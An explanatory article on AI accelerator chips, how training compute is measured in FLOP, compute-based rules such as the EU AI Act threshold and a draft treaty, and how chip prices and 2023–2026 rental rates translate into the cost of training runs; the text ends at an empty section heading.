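# The cost of AI accelerator chips and who can train large models under a compute-based rule

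## What are AI accelerators, training compute and compute-based rules?

A compute-based rule is a law, or a clause in an international agreement, that applies to people according to how much computing they use to train an AI model or how many AI chips they hold. During training, a model adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, as it processes a large body of data. Nearly all of this work is arithmetic, commonly measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). One FLOP is one addition or multiplication of two numbers that may have a fractional part. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) describes two early examples of compute-based rules: a 2023 US executive order with a threshold of 10^26 operations, and the European Union's AI Act, with a threshold of 10^25. President Trump later revoked the executive order.

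A single Nvidia H100, the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024, would take about four months to perform 10^22 floating-point operations (FLOP) at half its top speed, so someone with one chip could reach that total. Performing 10^26 FLOP would take the same chip some 3,200 years. A law that applied above 10^26 FLOP would therefore cover only organisations that can run many thousands of chips together. How much compute anyone else could use depends largely on what the chips cost, and calculating it involves several units that are easy to confuse.

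### What an accelerator does

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. *What you need to know about AI chips*, from the research group Epoch AI, gives Nvidia's H100 family, Google's TPU and Amazon's Trainium as leading examples. A laptop's central processor runs a few streams of instructions, each as fast as it can, and copes well with programs that branch often ("if this, do that"). An accelerator performs the same step on thousands of numbers at once. A University of Illinois course text compares this to a kitchen in which someone calls out each step and all the cooks carry it out together. That works well when all the dishes follow one recipe and badly when each needs its own decisions. Training suits accelerators because it consists mostly of multiplying large tables of numbers, and each entry in the resulting table can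 be calculated independently.

The H100 descends from graphics chips, but much of its speed comes from circuits not needed for graphics. Lockwood, in a technical note on the chip, counts 16,896 general arithmetic cores and 528 "tensor cores", which do little except multiply tables of numbers in small blocks. The general cores perform 67 trillion operations per second on 32-bit numbers. The tensor cores perform 989 trillion on 16-bit numbers, about fifteen times as many, and the shorter numbers account for only about a factor of two. CSET's *AI Chips*, which predates the H100, estimated that AI work costs tens to thousands of times as much on older or general-purpose chips.

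An accelerator's useful speed depends on how quickly it can read data from memory. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of fast memory, the type of component that Epoch AI identifies as the most expensive part of an AI chip, and can read 3.35 terabytes from it each second. Because the chip can perform 989 trillion operations per second, it must perform roughly 300 operations on each byte it reads to keep its arithmetic circuits busy. Memory size also determines how many chips are needed to hold a model. Llama 3.1-405B, a Meta model with 405 billion parameters, takes up 810 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which would fill ten H100s and part of an eleventh. Training also requires working data several times larger than the model itself.

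A big model must therefore be spread over many chips, which must continually exchange partial results. According to NVIDIA, its NVLink connection carries 900 gigabytes per second for each H100, compared with 128 for the standard PCIe connection found in ordinary computers. Home internet connections are far slower still, so a thousand gaming cards in a thousand homes are a poor substitute for the same cards in one building. Memory and connections between chips matter even more when a finished model answers its users. Epoch AI reported on its *AI chips* page in November 2026 that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year on an index that accounts for memory and communication between chips, compared with 2.6-fold for computing speed alone.

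### An amount and a speed

FLOP (floating-point operations) are a count of the computation done, and FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second) is the speed of a chip or group of chips. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens FLOP to the distance a car has travelled, which makes FLOP/s the car's speed. A model's "training compute" is the total FLOP used to train it. Heim and Koessler give the example of an Nvidia A100, the predecessor of the H100, which has a speed of 312 trillion FLOP/s and would perform 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP in a week at that speed.

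No chip keeps up its top speed for a week of real training, since it loses time waiting for memory, for other chips and for repairs. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is its utilisation, typically 30 to 50 per cent. At 40 per cent the A100's week yields about 7.5 × 10^19 FLOP. The whole relation is a single multiplication:

total FLOP = number of chips × peak FLOP/s of each chip × utilisation × seconds of training

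IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* cites an Epoch AI estimate that about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute came from using more chips, 33 per cent from longer training runs and 27 per cent from faster chips.

Training compute can also be estimated without knowing the hardware. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) call this the parameter-based approach in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a report for the European Commission's research centre. For an ordinary language model, the rule of thumb is six operations per parameter for each token, or fragment of a word, in the training data. Llama 3.1-405B has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10^25 operations. If this total differs widely from the hardware-based one, an inspector can ask the developer why.

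There is less agreement on which computation to count than on how to calculate the total. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first phase, because later adjustments usually added about 1 per cent to it, and at most about 14 per cent in the large cases they knew of. A recital of the AI Act also includes later phases and the generation of synthetic training data. A year later, Erben and colleagues, including Heim, recommended counting by default all computation that contributes directly to a deployed model's parameters, with specific exclusions. They say they would probably have given different advice a year earlier because training methods had changed so quickly.

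### Number formats and the H100-equivalent

A computer stores each value in a fixed number of bits, and using fewer bits makes the value less precise. Low precision is good enough for much of AI, and halving the bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. According to Epoch AI, the common formats have shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or even 4, and they can shrink little further, if at all.

A chip thus has several rated speeds, and the published ones are easy to misread. NVIDIA's specifications list 1,979 trillion FLOP/s for the H100 at 16 bits and 3,958 trillion at 8 bits. According to a footnote in a datasheet from NVIDIA (2024), both figures assume "sparsity", a technique in which the chip skips numbers that the developer has set to zero in a regular pattern. Without sparsity, the speeds halve to 989 trillion at 16 bits and 1,979 trillion at 8 bits. Because 1,979 trillion is both the 16-bit speed with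 sparsity and the 8-bit speed without it, a reader who confuses the two will be wrong by a factor of two.

A legal limit on training compute must define which operations count, or a developer could lower the total by changing the number format. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty that counts either the operations performed or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. The treaty was written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that wants a halt to the development of AI far beyond human ability.

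To add up chips of different makes, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents by dividing the chips' total computing speed by that of one H100. Scher and colleagues use the H100's 16-bit speed, 989 trillion FLOP/s. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* uses its 8-bit speed, about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, on the grounds that 8-bit formats are now common in training at the major laboratories. The choice seldom affects comparisons between chips, because most chips speed up by a similar factor when they switch from 16-bit to 8-bit. An A100 counts as about a third of an H100, and Google's TPUv7 as about 2.3 H100s.

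The choice between 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic does matter when converting H100-equivalents to FLOP. Scher and colleagues define their unit at 16 bits but calculate training times at 8 bits, and find that sixteen H100s at 50 per cent utilisation reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days. At 16 bits, the same chips would take over two weeks. Total Processing Performance avoids this problem by multiplying speed by bit length. The H100 scores about 15,800 in either format, since 989 × 16 and 1,979 × 8 are nearly equal.

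### From 10^22 to 10^26

Each step in the exponent is a factor of ten, so 10^26 is ten thousand times 10^22. The table assumes 8-bit arithmetic and 50 per cent utilisation, the favourable assumptions used by Scher and colleagues, for both a small cluster and a very large one. The DeepSeek figure also comes from Scher and colleagues, and the GPT-3 figure comes from the Institute for Law & AI's article. The other three are estimates by Epoch AI.

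| Total FLOP | In words | Time on 16 H100s | Time on 100,000 H100s | A model above this line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^22 | ten billion trillion | 7.3 days | under 2 minutes | a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-3 (2 × 10^22) |
| 10^23 | a hundred billion trillion | 73 days | 17 minutes | the smallest of Meta's Llama 3 models (7.2 × 10^23) |
| 10^24 | a trillion trillion | 2 years | 3 hours | DeepSeek-V3 (3 × 10^24) |
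| 10^25 | ten trillion trillion | 20 years | 28 hours | OpenAI's GPT-4 (2.1 × 10^25) |
| 10^26 | a hundred trillion trillion | 200 years | 12 days | xAI's Grok-3 (4.6 × 10^26) |

The estimates for models vary in precision. Meta published the size of its models and of their training data, so the Llama estimate is fairly exact. Epoch AI based its GPT-4 estimate on what it could learn about the hardware and the length of the run, and labels the result low-precision. In mid-2026, the largest run Epoch AI knew of was xAI's Grok 4, which it estimated at about 5 × 10^26.

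### Two kinds of line

Most discussion concerns the training-run threshold, which is set by the total FLOP used to train one model. A rule can also use a hardware threshold, set by the number or combined speed of the chips in one place or under one owner. Heim and Koessler note that the US order also had a hardware threshold, for large computing clusters, and that it applies to possessing the machines, which their owner may use to run models as well as to train them.

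The draft by Scher and colleagues limits both chips and training compute. Any group of chips that exceeds 16 H100-equivalents, or the memory of 16 H100s, must be kept in a declared and monitored facility. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, work on a task together, or are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. Someone who stays under the chip limit can pass 10^22 FLOP in a week or two, but needs two years of uninterrupted running to reach 10^24. The chip limit therefore makes the training limit somewhat harder to break, even where chips are not monitored.

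Above either kind of threshold, a rule may require the developer to report the work, subject it to monitoring or prior approval, or prohibit it. The treaty draft uses all of these measures, depending on the size of the run. It imposes no duties on runs below 10^22 FLOP. For runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, the developer's government must report the run in advance, with the training code and data, and inspectors must approve it and may monitor it. Above 10^24 FLOP, the draft bans training, with exceptions for uses such as medical technology. The US order asked for notification and test results above 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the level at which the treaty draft bans training.

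### Why regulators count computation

Regulators want to know how dangerous a model will be, but nobody can measure that before the model exists. Training compute can be estimated earlier, because developers have to plan a large run in detail to budget for it and so can state the expected FLOP before starting. The total is a single number that is easy to calculate afterwards. Outsiders can check it, since a company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long without seeing the customer's data or code. A developer who reduces compute to stay below a rule's threshold will, with the same methods, get a weaker model. Heim and Koessler make all of these points in concluding that training compute is the best first filter available.

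Their argument also depends on computation tracking capability. More computation lowers a model's prediction error, lower error tends to go with greater ability, and greater ability tends to go with greater risk. Each link is loose, so they call computation only a "very crude proxy" for risk. Epoch AI in effect tested part of this chain by taking models of known training compute, hiding the figure for each in turn, and estimating it from the model's scores on standard tests. The estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and by more than four for DeepSeek-V2. That error is small enough to distinguish models that differ a hundredfold in computation, but much too large to conclude that a model just above a compute threshold is more capable than one just below it.

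The test also compared models from roughly the same generation. Better methods let later models do more with the same computation, and Erben and colleagues find that the link between pre-training computation and capability has weakened as developers use more computation for the model's reasoning while answering. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* also points out that Grok 4 learned from more data than any earlier model but was not markedly better than smaller rivals such as GPT-5.

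How much this matters depends on what the rule requires above the threshold. If developers only have to file a report, catching a harmless model by mistake does little harm. Heim and Koessler want compute to determine which models get a closer look, and tests of the model itself to determine most of what follows. They add that stricter requirements call for higher thresholds. Scher and colleagues would prohibit training above a low threshold. They would also prefer to limit capability directly, but they accept that their threshold will stop some harmless work, because no one can confidently predict before training what a model will be able to do, and because they regard a threshold set too high as potentially fatal.

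Another reason for regulators to count computation is that it tracks cost. Chip costs rise roughly in proportion to the number of FLOP, so a training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about ten times as much as one of 10^25. A high threshold therefore exempts start-ups, small businesses and university laboratories without the law having to name them, as long as they cannot afford that much computing.

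## What does an AI accelerator cost, and why?

An Nvidia H100 cost about $26,000 in 2025, slightly less than in earlier years. Epoch AI uses $30,000 as a representative price for 2023 and $28,000 for 2024. Newer chips cost more. Morgan Stanley estimates that Nvidia charges the largest cloud companies about $55,000 for each chip in its 2026 generation, Rubin, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's memory costs soar 485%*.

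Large buyers mostly buy these newer chips in racks, which are tall cabinets. Nvidia's current racks each hold 72 GPUs (graphics processing units, still the industry's term for Nvidia's accelerators) along with ordinary processors, switches, memory and liquid cooling. The GB200 and GB300 racks contain Blackwell chips, the generation between the H100 and Rubin, and the VR200 rack contains Rubin chips.

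The table measures speed by Total Processing Performance, which adjusts for differences in number format, and scales it so that the H100 equals 1. Speed per dollar is scaled so that the H100 at its 2025 price equals 1.

| Chip | Price per chip | Speed | Speed per dollar | Price of a 72-chip rack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | about $13,000 | 0.32 | 0.65 | – |
| H100 in 2023 | $30,000 | 1 | 0.82 | – |
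| H100 in 2024 | $28,000 | 1 | 0.90 | – |
| H100 in 2025 | $26,000 | 1 | 1.00 | – |
| GB200 | about $37,000 | 2.5 | 1.76 | $2.8–3.4 million |
| GB300 | about $42,000 | 3.8 | 2.33 | about $4 million, or $6–6.5 million |
| Rubin | about $55,000 | 8.8 | 4.2 | about $7.8 million, or $5–7 million |

Epoch AI supplies the H100 prices and the speed per dollar of every chip except Rubin, adjusted for inflation. The prices of the A100, GB200 and GB300, in 2025 dollars, are each chip's speed divided by its speed per dollar. Rubin's speed is Nvidia's specification for training. Where the last column has two prices, the first is Morgan Stanley's. The second price, like the GB200 price in that column, comes from an industry source quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Price of Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 racks skyrockets*.

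From the A100 to Rubin, the price of a chip rose about fourfold while its speed rose about 28-fold. This pattern began before the A100. Nvidia's P100 cost $5,700 in 2016. The H100 cost $34,000 at its release in 2022, but Epoch AI finds that it does seventeen times as much computation per dollar. Under a rule that counts FLOP, a more expensive chip can therefore put the threshold within reach of more people if it lowers the cost per FLOP.

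Only developers who can train with 4-bit numbers get all of the latest gain. According to Nvidia's specifications, a GB300 is 1.5 times as fast as a GB200 at 4 bits but no faster at 8 bits. At 8 bits, either chip is about as fast as 2.5 H100s, so developers who train at that precision get less speed per dollar from the GB300.

The 72 Rubin chips in a VR200 rack cost just under $4 million at $55,000 each. That is about half of Morgan Stanley's figure for the whole rack, so the buyer pays about $108,000 for each working chip. Memory of all kinds accounts for about $2 million, 435 per cent more than in a GB300 rack. Tom's Hardware attributes much of the increase to two changes. The rack has 54 terabytes of memory for its ordinary processors, against 17 in a GB200 rack, and it includes about $1 million of flash storage, which the GB200 rack almost entirely lacked. Even so, a VR200 rack has about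 3.5 times the speed of a GB300 rack at 8-bit precision for just under twice the price.

### Why one chip has many prices

Nvidia has never confirmed list prices for its racks, and most AI chips have no single recommended price. Analysts estimate prices from reported deals, remarks by executives and the value of large orders. When Epoch AI finds only a range, it takes the geometric mean of the two ends.

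Quotes differ partly because they include different things. Epoch AI's $26,000 figure covers an H100 card or module but not the server it needs to run. A rack quote may or may not include storage. According to a source consulted by Tom's Hardware, many quotes are manufacturers' prices without a proper warranty. The same source said the GB200 racks were set up for training and the GB300 racks for running models, which may explain some of the large gap between their prices. It does not explain why Morgan Stanley's figure for a GB300 rack is a third lower than the source's. Tom's Hardware describes the numbers as "very thin ice" and trusts only their order of magnitude.

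The price also depends on the buyer. Morgan Stanley's $55,000 is a volume price for hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest clouds, and it applies to chips inside complete racks. Someone who wants one card buys it from a reseller. Spheron's *NVIDIA H100 GPU Price 2026* (2026), a price guide from a company that rents out GPUs, lists single H100 cards at $25,000 to $35,000 in July 2026. If those listings are typical, small buyers in 2026 were paying as much for an H100 as large buyers had paid three years earlier.

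Server makers add little to the price. They struggle to keep a 10 per cent margin on machines that cost millions, and Nvidia reportedly plans to ship them finished trays that would make up about 90 per cent of a server's cost. Most of the markup must therefore come earlier, when Nvidia sells the chip.

### What the price pays for

An accelerator has four main groups of components. The logic die is the silicon that does the arithmetic. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory beside it supply it with data. Advanced packaging joins the die and the memory on a common base. The fourth group is the remaining parts, including the board and the power supply. Epoch AI estimated the cost per chip of each group for chips designed by Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, then multiplied it by the number of chips produced.

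| Share of component cost | Early 2024 | Late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | 52% | 63% |
| Packaging | 19% | 15% |
| Logic | 14% | 13% |
| Other parts | 15% | about 10% |

The silicon that does the computing thus accounts for only about an eighth of the component cost, and memory for nearly two thirds. Memory's share could range from 54 to 73 per cent if every estimate is wrong in the least favourable direction. The share is growing partly because each chip carries more memory. Nvidia's H200, an H100 with larger memory, has 141 gigabytes, while the B300, the GPU in a GB300 rack, has 288, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer*. Total component spending rose from about $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and memory made up about $20 billion of the increase.

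Buyers paid far more for the finished chips than the $52 billion spent on components. Epoch AI's quarterly estimates add up to about $196 billion of spending on chips in 2025, including about $155 billion on Nvidia's. If all the components had gone into Nvidia's chips, they would have accounted for about a third of the price of those chips. The real share is lower because some of the components went into other companies' chips. Manufacturers also pay for components before anyone buys the chips, so with production growing, the $52 billion overstates the cost of the components in the chips sold that year.

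At least two thirds of the price of an Nvidia chip therefore goes to design, software, staff and profit rather than components. At the same ratio, a $42,000 GB300 would contain at most about $14,000 of components, including perhaps $9,000 of memory. More expensive memory raises the price, but scarcity matters more. Nvidia can charge three times the cost of the parts because its customers want more chips than they can get.

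### Chips that their owners design

Google and Amazon design accelerators mainly for their own data centres, and on paper these chips are by far the best value. According to Epoch AI, at the end of 2025 Google's TPU v6e offered 5.9 times the speed per dollar of an H100, Amazon's Trainium2 4.4 times, and a GB200 1.76 times.

Most of that gap exists because "price" means different things for different chips. Nvidia sells its chips to other companies, so Epoch AI uses the sale price, which includes Nvidia's margin. Google and Amazon did not sell theirs in the period covered, so Epoch AI estimates what each company paid its manufacturing partners. That amount covers the components and the partner's margin, which is usually much smaller than Nvidia's. As a rough calculation, if components make up a third of a GB200's price, pricing it at component cost alone would triple its score to about 5.3,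 close to the TPU v6e and above Trainium2. Most of Google and Amazon's advantage comes from not paying Nvidia's margin, though their chip designs may also be efficient.

Outsiders cannot buy at that price. Companies that rent a TPU or a Trainium through the cloud pay Google or Amazon a margin, which Epoch AI leaves out of its figures. Google and its partner Broadcom have recently begun to sell TPUs directly to other companies, and Epoch AI plans to use those sale prices once the sales enter its data. The low cost therefore widens the range of models that Google and Amazon can afford to train, but helps start-ups and universities much less.

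AMD and Huawei, like Nvidia, sell most of their chips to other companies, and their prices include the designer's margin. Epoch AI infers these prices from reported deals and orders, and warns that they are especially uncertain for chips sold into restricted markets. Its published series groups both companies with Cambricon (another Chinese designer), Nvidia's older chips for China and most of Google's TPUs. The group scored between 1.3 and 2.4 during 2025. Because the series counts the TPUs at cost and the other chips at sale price, the score cannot show whether an AMD or Huawei chip is better value than a GB200.

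AI chip buyers in China can get far less speed for their money than buyers elsewhere. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, where US export controls barred its faster chips. At the price buyers paid, the H20 gave about a third as much speed per dollar as the H100, but they still spent some $18 billion on it in 2024 and 2025. The same controls restrict Huawei's access to TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces nearly all other AI chips, so Huawei makes its Ascend chips through a separate manufacturing chain. Ascend chips were roughly 6 per cent of the AI chips sold in 2025.

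### How fast a dollar's worth of speed is growing

A comparison of individual chips gives each model equal weight, whether buyers took a thousand or a million. Epoch AI's series of performance per dollar instead weights each chip by sales. For each quarter it adds up the speed of all the chips sold and divides by all the money spent on them:

performance per dollar = sum of (speed of each chip × number sold) ÷ sum of (price of each chip × number sold)

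Speed here means Total Processing Performance, and prices are in constant 2025 dollars. The average speed per dollar is weighted by spending. If buyers spent $30 billion on chips that score 1 and $10 billion on chips that score 5, the average would be 2, because three quarters of the money went to the lower-scoring chips. Most of the spending went to Nvidia, so the series mostly reflects its prices. The best chip in the data, Google's TPU v6e, offers more than twice the average speed per dollar of late 2025.

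By this measure, speed per dollar rose 49 per cent a year between early 2023 and the end of 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The 90 per cent interval is 36 to 66 per cent. Epoch AI calculated it by repeatedly resampling the twelve quarters, so it reflects how unevenly the series grew but not any error in the prices.

Average speed per dollar grew unevenly. Until mid-2024 it improved by only about 6 per cent a year, while most of the money went on the H100, whose price fell slowly, and some went on the H20. It then roughly doubled within a year as Blackwell chips took over. Chips bought in 2025 gave 91 per cent more speed per dollar than those bought in 2024, which gave only 23 per cent more than those bought in 2023. The average hardly rose in the last quarter of 2025, when the switch to Blackwell was almost complete.

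A trend fitted to one jump between chip generations is a weak basis for a forecast. Using only the first and last quarters gives growth of about 40 per cent a year, and Epoch AI's longer comparison of successive chips gives a doubling only every 2.5 years. The series also uses peak speeds from specification sheets, including the GB300's 4-bit speed, which not every training run can use. It ends before 2026, when memory prices drove up the cost of complete racks.

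### Renting by the hour

Most people who train a model can rent the hardware instead of buying it. Rent is priced per GPU-hour, meaning one accelerator for one hour, and the rate depends heavily on how long the customer commits. "On-demand" customers pay by the hour and can leave at any time, while contract customers commit for months or years and usually pay part of the bill in advance.

*$2 H100s* (Cheah, 2024) reports that renting an H100 on demand cost about $8 an hour at the 2023 peak, when the chips were hard to find. By the time it was published, resellers were offering them for under $2 an hour. The research firm SemiAnalysis has tracked both on-demand and contract prices since 2023. Its price history, published alongside its *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology*, shows that customers with one-year contracts always paid far less than $8. The composite index in the table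 below combines hourly prices from many clouds and marketplaces with surveys of contract prices.

| Period | Composite index, per H100-hour | One-year contract, per H100-hour |
|---|---|---|
| First half of 2023 | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | $2.65–3.30 |
| Last quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $1.90–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $1.50–2.05 |
| March 2026 | $2.80 | $2.00–2.70 |
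| April 2026 | – | $2.10–2.70 |

The one-year price reached its low in October 2025, at $1.70 in the middle of the range, and rose almost 40 per cent to $2.35 by March 2026, while the composite index did not move. According to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage*, providers rarely change their on-demand prices, so when demand rises, capacity sells out before prices go up. On-demand H100s were sold out from February 2026, but posted prices did not reflect the shortage.

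EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives two hourly prices for mid-October 2026, $2.74 in an index of transactions with smaller cloud companies and a median of $3.53 across 36 advertised offers. Neither is comparable with the one-year price of $2.35 in March, so the difference between $2.35 and $2.74 doesn't reliably measure the rise since then. List prices at the largest clouds are higher still. IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026), a vendor's guide, lists H100 offers from $1.38 to $12.29 an hour in July.

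A budget of $1 million would have rented an H100 for about 125,000 hours at the 2023 peak price, 590,000 hours at the October 2025 low, and 365,000 hours at the October 2026 transaction price. Between October 2025 and October 2026, the amount of training that budget could buy on the same chip fell by more than a third.

### Why a four-year-old chip became dearer

H100 rental prices rose, although most people in the business had expected them to fall as more Blackwell chips, which do the same work at a lower cost, came into service. Financial analysts criticised cloud companies that assumed their GPUs would keep their value for six years.

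SemiAnalysis attributes the rise mainly to demand. In early 2026 companies began to use AI agents, which carry out long tasks in many steps and use far more computing than a single chatbot reply. Image and video generators and freely downloadable models added to demand. Anthropic, which needs chips to serve its customers' requests, nearly tripled its annualised revenue in one quarter, from $9 billion to over $25 billion. The newest racks are best for running very large models, but the H100 still gave the best value for some training work, so the older chips stayed in use.

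Separately, rising memory prices tightened supply. Early in 2026, contract prices for common types of server memory were heading towards four to five times their level a year earlier. Server makers raised prices by more than the extra cost, and some cloud companies delayed or abandoned new clusters because they no longer expected a good return. AI laboratories also renewed their leases on old H100s, some into 2028, which kept those chips off the market. Some customers renewed at the rate they had agreed two or three years earlier, which is unusual for computer hardware.

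SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in this market because it sells price data and arranges some rentals. But its contract index is based on a monthly survey of more than 100 buyers and sellers, and its account fits the prices. Cheaper new chips lower the rental price of older ones only when enough new chips are available.

By late November 2026, the evidence on AI prices was mixed. *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time* (Phillips, 2026) reported that GPU rents had risen over the year while the price of using AI models had plunged, as cheap open models spread and OpenAI and Anthropic undercut each other. A fall in the price of using models is therefore not evidence that training has become cheaper. In the same weeks, The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* described a sudden surplus of hardware, and its *Some AI Developers Are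 Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* cited brokers who said that some AI start-ups were quietly trying to rent out servers they no longer needed. SpaceX, which rents out chips from its own data centres, cut its rent for a Blackwell from $15.50 an hour to about $11 (Parekh, 2026, *AI*).

The published indexes showed no general fall in rental prices by early December. *Бульбашка ШІ тримається упевнено* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, gives two hourly prices for Nvidia's B200, a Blackwell chip: $8.92 from the index company Ornn, up from $6.38 three months before, and $6.62 from SemiAnalysis, up from $5.52. Ornn recorded one small drop in on-demand rents, when a new US rule barred Chinese customers from using advanced chips remotely. SpaceX was still charging more than either index after its cut, so the cut may only have brought an unusually high price closer to the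 market.

The indexes could also be missing a fall in prices elsewhere. Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market* points out that Ornn and its rival Silicon Data rely on the hourly prices of smaller clouds and have no access to the private contracts of companies such as Google and Meta. A surplus that began with the largest customers could take time to appear in their figures. The hourly prices are what matter to a small customer, and in early December 2026 a Blackwell chip cost 20 to 40 per cent more to rent than at the end of the summer.

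## How does the price of a chip become the price of a training run?

Renting a chip for an hour buys a predictable amount of computation, equal to the chip's peak speed times its utilisation times 3,600 seconds. Dividing the computation a training run requires by that amount gives the number of GPU-hours, and multiplying those hours by the hourly rent gives the price.

GPU-hours = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600)

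cost = GPU-hours × price per GPU-hour

The cost of a training run depends on only four things: the amount of computation, the hourly rent per chip, the speed of the chip and how well the developer uses it. Neither line includes the number of chips or the length of the run. Ten thousand chips for a day and a hundred chips for a hundred days both use 240,000 GPU-hours, so they cost the same at a flat hourly rate.

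### Clark's calculation and its update

*What does 10^25 versus 10^26 mean?* (Clark, 2024) uses this method to price the American and European thresholds. Clark's example assumes H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at about 2,000 trillion FLOP/s, 40 per cent utilisation, and a bulk rate of $2 per chip-hour. Each chip then sustains 8 × 10^14 FLOP/s, or 2.88 × 10^18 FLOP per hour. A run of 10^26 FLOP needs 34.7 million chip-hours, which cost $69 million.

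A run of 10^25 costs a tenth of that, $6.9 million. The published calculation for this smaller run has a misprint, showing 1e26 instead of 1e25 divided by the hourly output. The published answer is correct, but calculating the line as printed gives a figure ten times too high.

Clark then multiplies both results by 1.5 to allow for bugs, cluster faults and mistakes during training. That gives $104 million for 10^26 and $10.4 million for 10^25. The 1.5 is a practitioner's round number, not a measurement. The 40 per cent figure is slightly better supported, since Google claimed about 46 per cent for its PaLM model.

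The $2 rate assumes a bulk discount. The transaction index EconoTimes reported for mid-October 2026, which gives more weight to larger rentals, was $2.74 an hour. At that rate, 10^26 FLOP costs $95 million, or $143 million with the allowance for failures.

The type of contract can matter as much as the date. At the one-year rate that SemiAnalysis recorded in October 2025, $1.70 an hour, the same 34.7 million GPU-hours cost $59 million. At the March 2026 rate of $2.35 they cost $82 million, and at the median advertised price of October 2026, $3.53, they cost $123 million. Utilisation has an effect of similar size. At a fixed rent of $2.74 an hour, a drop in utilisation from 50 to 30 per cent raises the cost from $76 million to $127 million.

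The table uses the October 2026 rent of $2.74 and 40 per cent utilisation for runs of every size, and leaves out the allowance for failures. It rounds the H100's speed to 2,000 trillion FLOP/s at 8 bits and 1,000 trillion at 16 bits.

| Total FLOP | GPU-hours at 8 bits | Cost at 8 bits | Cost at 16 bits | H100s for a 100-day run at 8 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 35 | $95 | $190 | under 1 |
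| 10^21 | 347 | $950 | $1,900 | under 1 |
| 10^22 | 3,470 | $9,500 | $19,000 | 2 |
| 10^23 | 34,700 | $95,000 | $190,000 | 15 |
| 10^24 | 347,000 | $950,000 | $1.9 million | 145 |
| 10^25 | 3.47 million | $9.5 million | $19 million | 1,450 |
| 10^26 | 34.7 million | $95 million | $190 million | 14,500 |
| 10^27 | 347 million | $950 million | $1.9 billion | 145,000 |

A run of 10^20 FLOP takes one H100 about a day and a half. The prices for the largest runs are calculated from a rental index rather than quoted by a provider. The index tracks rentals from smaller clouds, and a customer who wanted 145,000 H100s at once would have to negotiate a price.

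Using 16-bit instead of 8-bit arithmetic about doubles the cost of each operation. A developer with $1 million can reach 10^24 FLOP at 8 bits but only about half that at 16 bits, and one who mixes the formats will fall somewhere between. Under any rule that counts an 8-bit operation as a whole operation, as the treaty draft by Scher and colleagues does, 8-bit arithmetic is the cheapest way to reach the threshold. A developer who wants to stay below the threshold has some reason to spend the permitted operations on more precise 16-bit arithmetic, at twice the price.

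### Does a newer chip make the run cheaper?

A newer chip lowers the cost of a FLOP only if speed rises by a larger factor than rent. In Clark's 2024 figures, an A100 rented for $0.80 an hour, less than half the price of an H100, but 10^26 FLOP still cost less on H100s ($69 million) than on A100s ($119 million).

Even that comparison favoured the older chip, since Clark assumed 60 per cent utilisation for the A100. At 40 per cent for both chips, the A100 run would cost $178 million. An H100 run would cost about $140 million at 16 bits, the format the A100 has to use because it does not support 8-bit arithmetic. Most of the saving therefore came from training at 8 bits, and a developer who could not do that gained much less from the upgrade.

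By the same test, whether Nvidia's B200 saves money depends on when in 2026 it is rented. A B200 is about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 at 8-bit precision, so when H100s rent for $2.74 an hour, it saves money only if it rents for less than $6.85. In spring 2026, the SemiAnalysis index put a B200 at just $3.68 an hour, when an H100 cost about $2.80. At those prices, a run of 10^26 FLOP would have cost $51 million on B200s and $97 million on H100s.

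By the end of the year the saving had almost gone. At the SemiAnalysis price of $6.62 in early December, the run costs $92 million on B200s, barely less than the $95 million on H100s. At Ornn's price of $8.92 it costs $124 million. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) gives a price of $9.52 for late November, at which the run costs $132 million. These comparisons are somewhat biased against the B200, because the H100 price is from October and H100 rents were also rising in late November. The sources also measure prices differently. Still, none of these figures is evidence that a customer who switched to Blackwell in December 2026 would have saved much.

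This is to be expected in a shortage. When customers can choose between two scarce chips, the owner of the faster one can raise its rent until a FLOP costs about the same on both. Customers who pay the higher rent can finish sooner or use fewer chips. A run that takes 100 days on 14,500 H100s takes 40 days on the same number of B200s, or 100 days on about 5,800 B200s. The smaller number of chips is easier to connect and less likely to produce a failure on any given day.

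The B300 rented for $10.85 an hour in late November. At that price, an 8-bit training run of 10^26 FLOP costs about $151 million, which is a poor bargain because the B300 is no faster than a B200 in that format. At 4 bits, the B300 performs about 7.5 times as many operations per second as an H100 does at 8 bits, and the cost of the run falls to $50 million. The cheapest way to perform a given number of FLOP may therefore be open only to developers who know how to train a good model at 4 bits.

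### Renting, buying and using up

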